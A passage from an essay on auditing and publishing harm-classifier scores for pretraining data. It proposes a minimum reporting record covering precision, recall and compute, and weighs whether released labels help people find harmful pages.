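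Maini and colleagues found fewer of these phrases in documents with lower harm scores. This is some evidence that the counts track harm, though we would see the same pattern if the classifier reacted to the same words. Rewriting the documents also reduced the counts. Maini and colleagues point out that the counts should not fall to zero, because the rewritten text still explains sensitive subjects. But a rewriting model could lower the counts by avoiding the phrases without removing any harm.

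The counts would be more useful if the publisher read 100 random matches in each category and reported how many come from harmful text. If a category has 50 matches per million tokens and 8 of the 100 come from harmful text, the card would list about 4 harmful matches per million tokens. That estimate would still leave out harmful text that contains none of the phrases.

The chart of scores also needs correcting. For the text that Minder and colleagues scored, it would show 1.0% of documents at level 5, but their audit implies that only about 0.03% of all documents were correctly placed there.

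### A minimum record for published scores

The record below is a proposal, not an existing standard. The last column fills it in for the harm scores of Minder and colleagues.

| Entry | What to publish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Document identifiers, a hash of the scored text, and how much of each document the scorer read | Identifiers, with one score per unique document in each file |
| Rubric | The full wording of every level | The 0 to 5 rubric of Maini and colleagues |
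| Scorer | The exact model and, for a language model, the prompt | The gte-large classifier from Safety Pretraining |
| Reference labels | Who or what labelled which sample, with the original labels | Claude Opus 4.6, on 1,975 documents scored 3 to 5 |
| Precision by level | The share of documents at each level that belong there | 2.7% at level 5 |
| Recall by level | The share of truly harmful documents found, with an interval | Unknown, because the audit covered nothing below level 3 |
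| Errors by group and language | False positives and misses for each | Not covered by the audit |
| Compute | GPU-hours and type of GPU | About 579 hours on GH200s |

The first three entries and the last take very little work because the publisher already has the information. The rest require an audit, and a small team may not be able to complete them all. The team should still publish the record and mark the gaps, so that others can see what remains to be tested. Recall deserves priority because a reuser needs far more labels to measure it than to measure precision.

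The compute entry helps a reuser decide whether to use the old scores or rescore the text. At $3 per GPU-hour, rescoring the entire pool of Minder and colleagues would cost about $1,700, which may be less than the cost of working out why the published scores don't match the text.

### Helping people find harmful text

Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their safety and privacy labels to look for unsafe or private content. They say the risk is limited because the release contains only labels and short descriptions, not the documents. Leaving out the documents is weak protection, since they designed the labels to be joined to corpora that anyone can download, and a one-sentence English summary of each document makes searching easier.

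Even an inaccurate score can speed up such a search. Based on the audit by Minder and colleagues, someone reading only documents scored 5 would find a severe one in about every 37, while someone reading at random might have to read up to about 2,600 to find one. The scores could therefore make the search up to 70 times as fast.

Withholding the scores wouldn't prevent this, because the classifier is public and running it on a million documents would cost about $1.50 at the price above. Publishing only the filtered text wouldn't hide much either. If the original corpus is public, anyone can compare document identifiers between the two versions to see what the filter removed. Someone who wants instructions for a particular crime would also do better with a search engine than with a list of pages that are mostly spam and source code. For a broad harm score, the benefit of letting others find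 its mistakes seems greater than the added risk.

Narrow labels are riskier to publish. An accurate list of pages that expose private addresses, or that explain how to make a biological weapon, would save a malicious reader most of the work of finding them. A developer could publish the totals and error rates, and share the labels for individual documents only with auditors they trust. They would also have to avoid releasing a version of the corpus that lacks only these pages, because anyone could compare it with the full version and recover the list. Developers should report material showing child abuse to the authorities and delete it, and should never index it. If a page gives a private person's home address, the developer can redact the address in the corpus and ask the website to remove it before publishing any label that points to the page.
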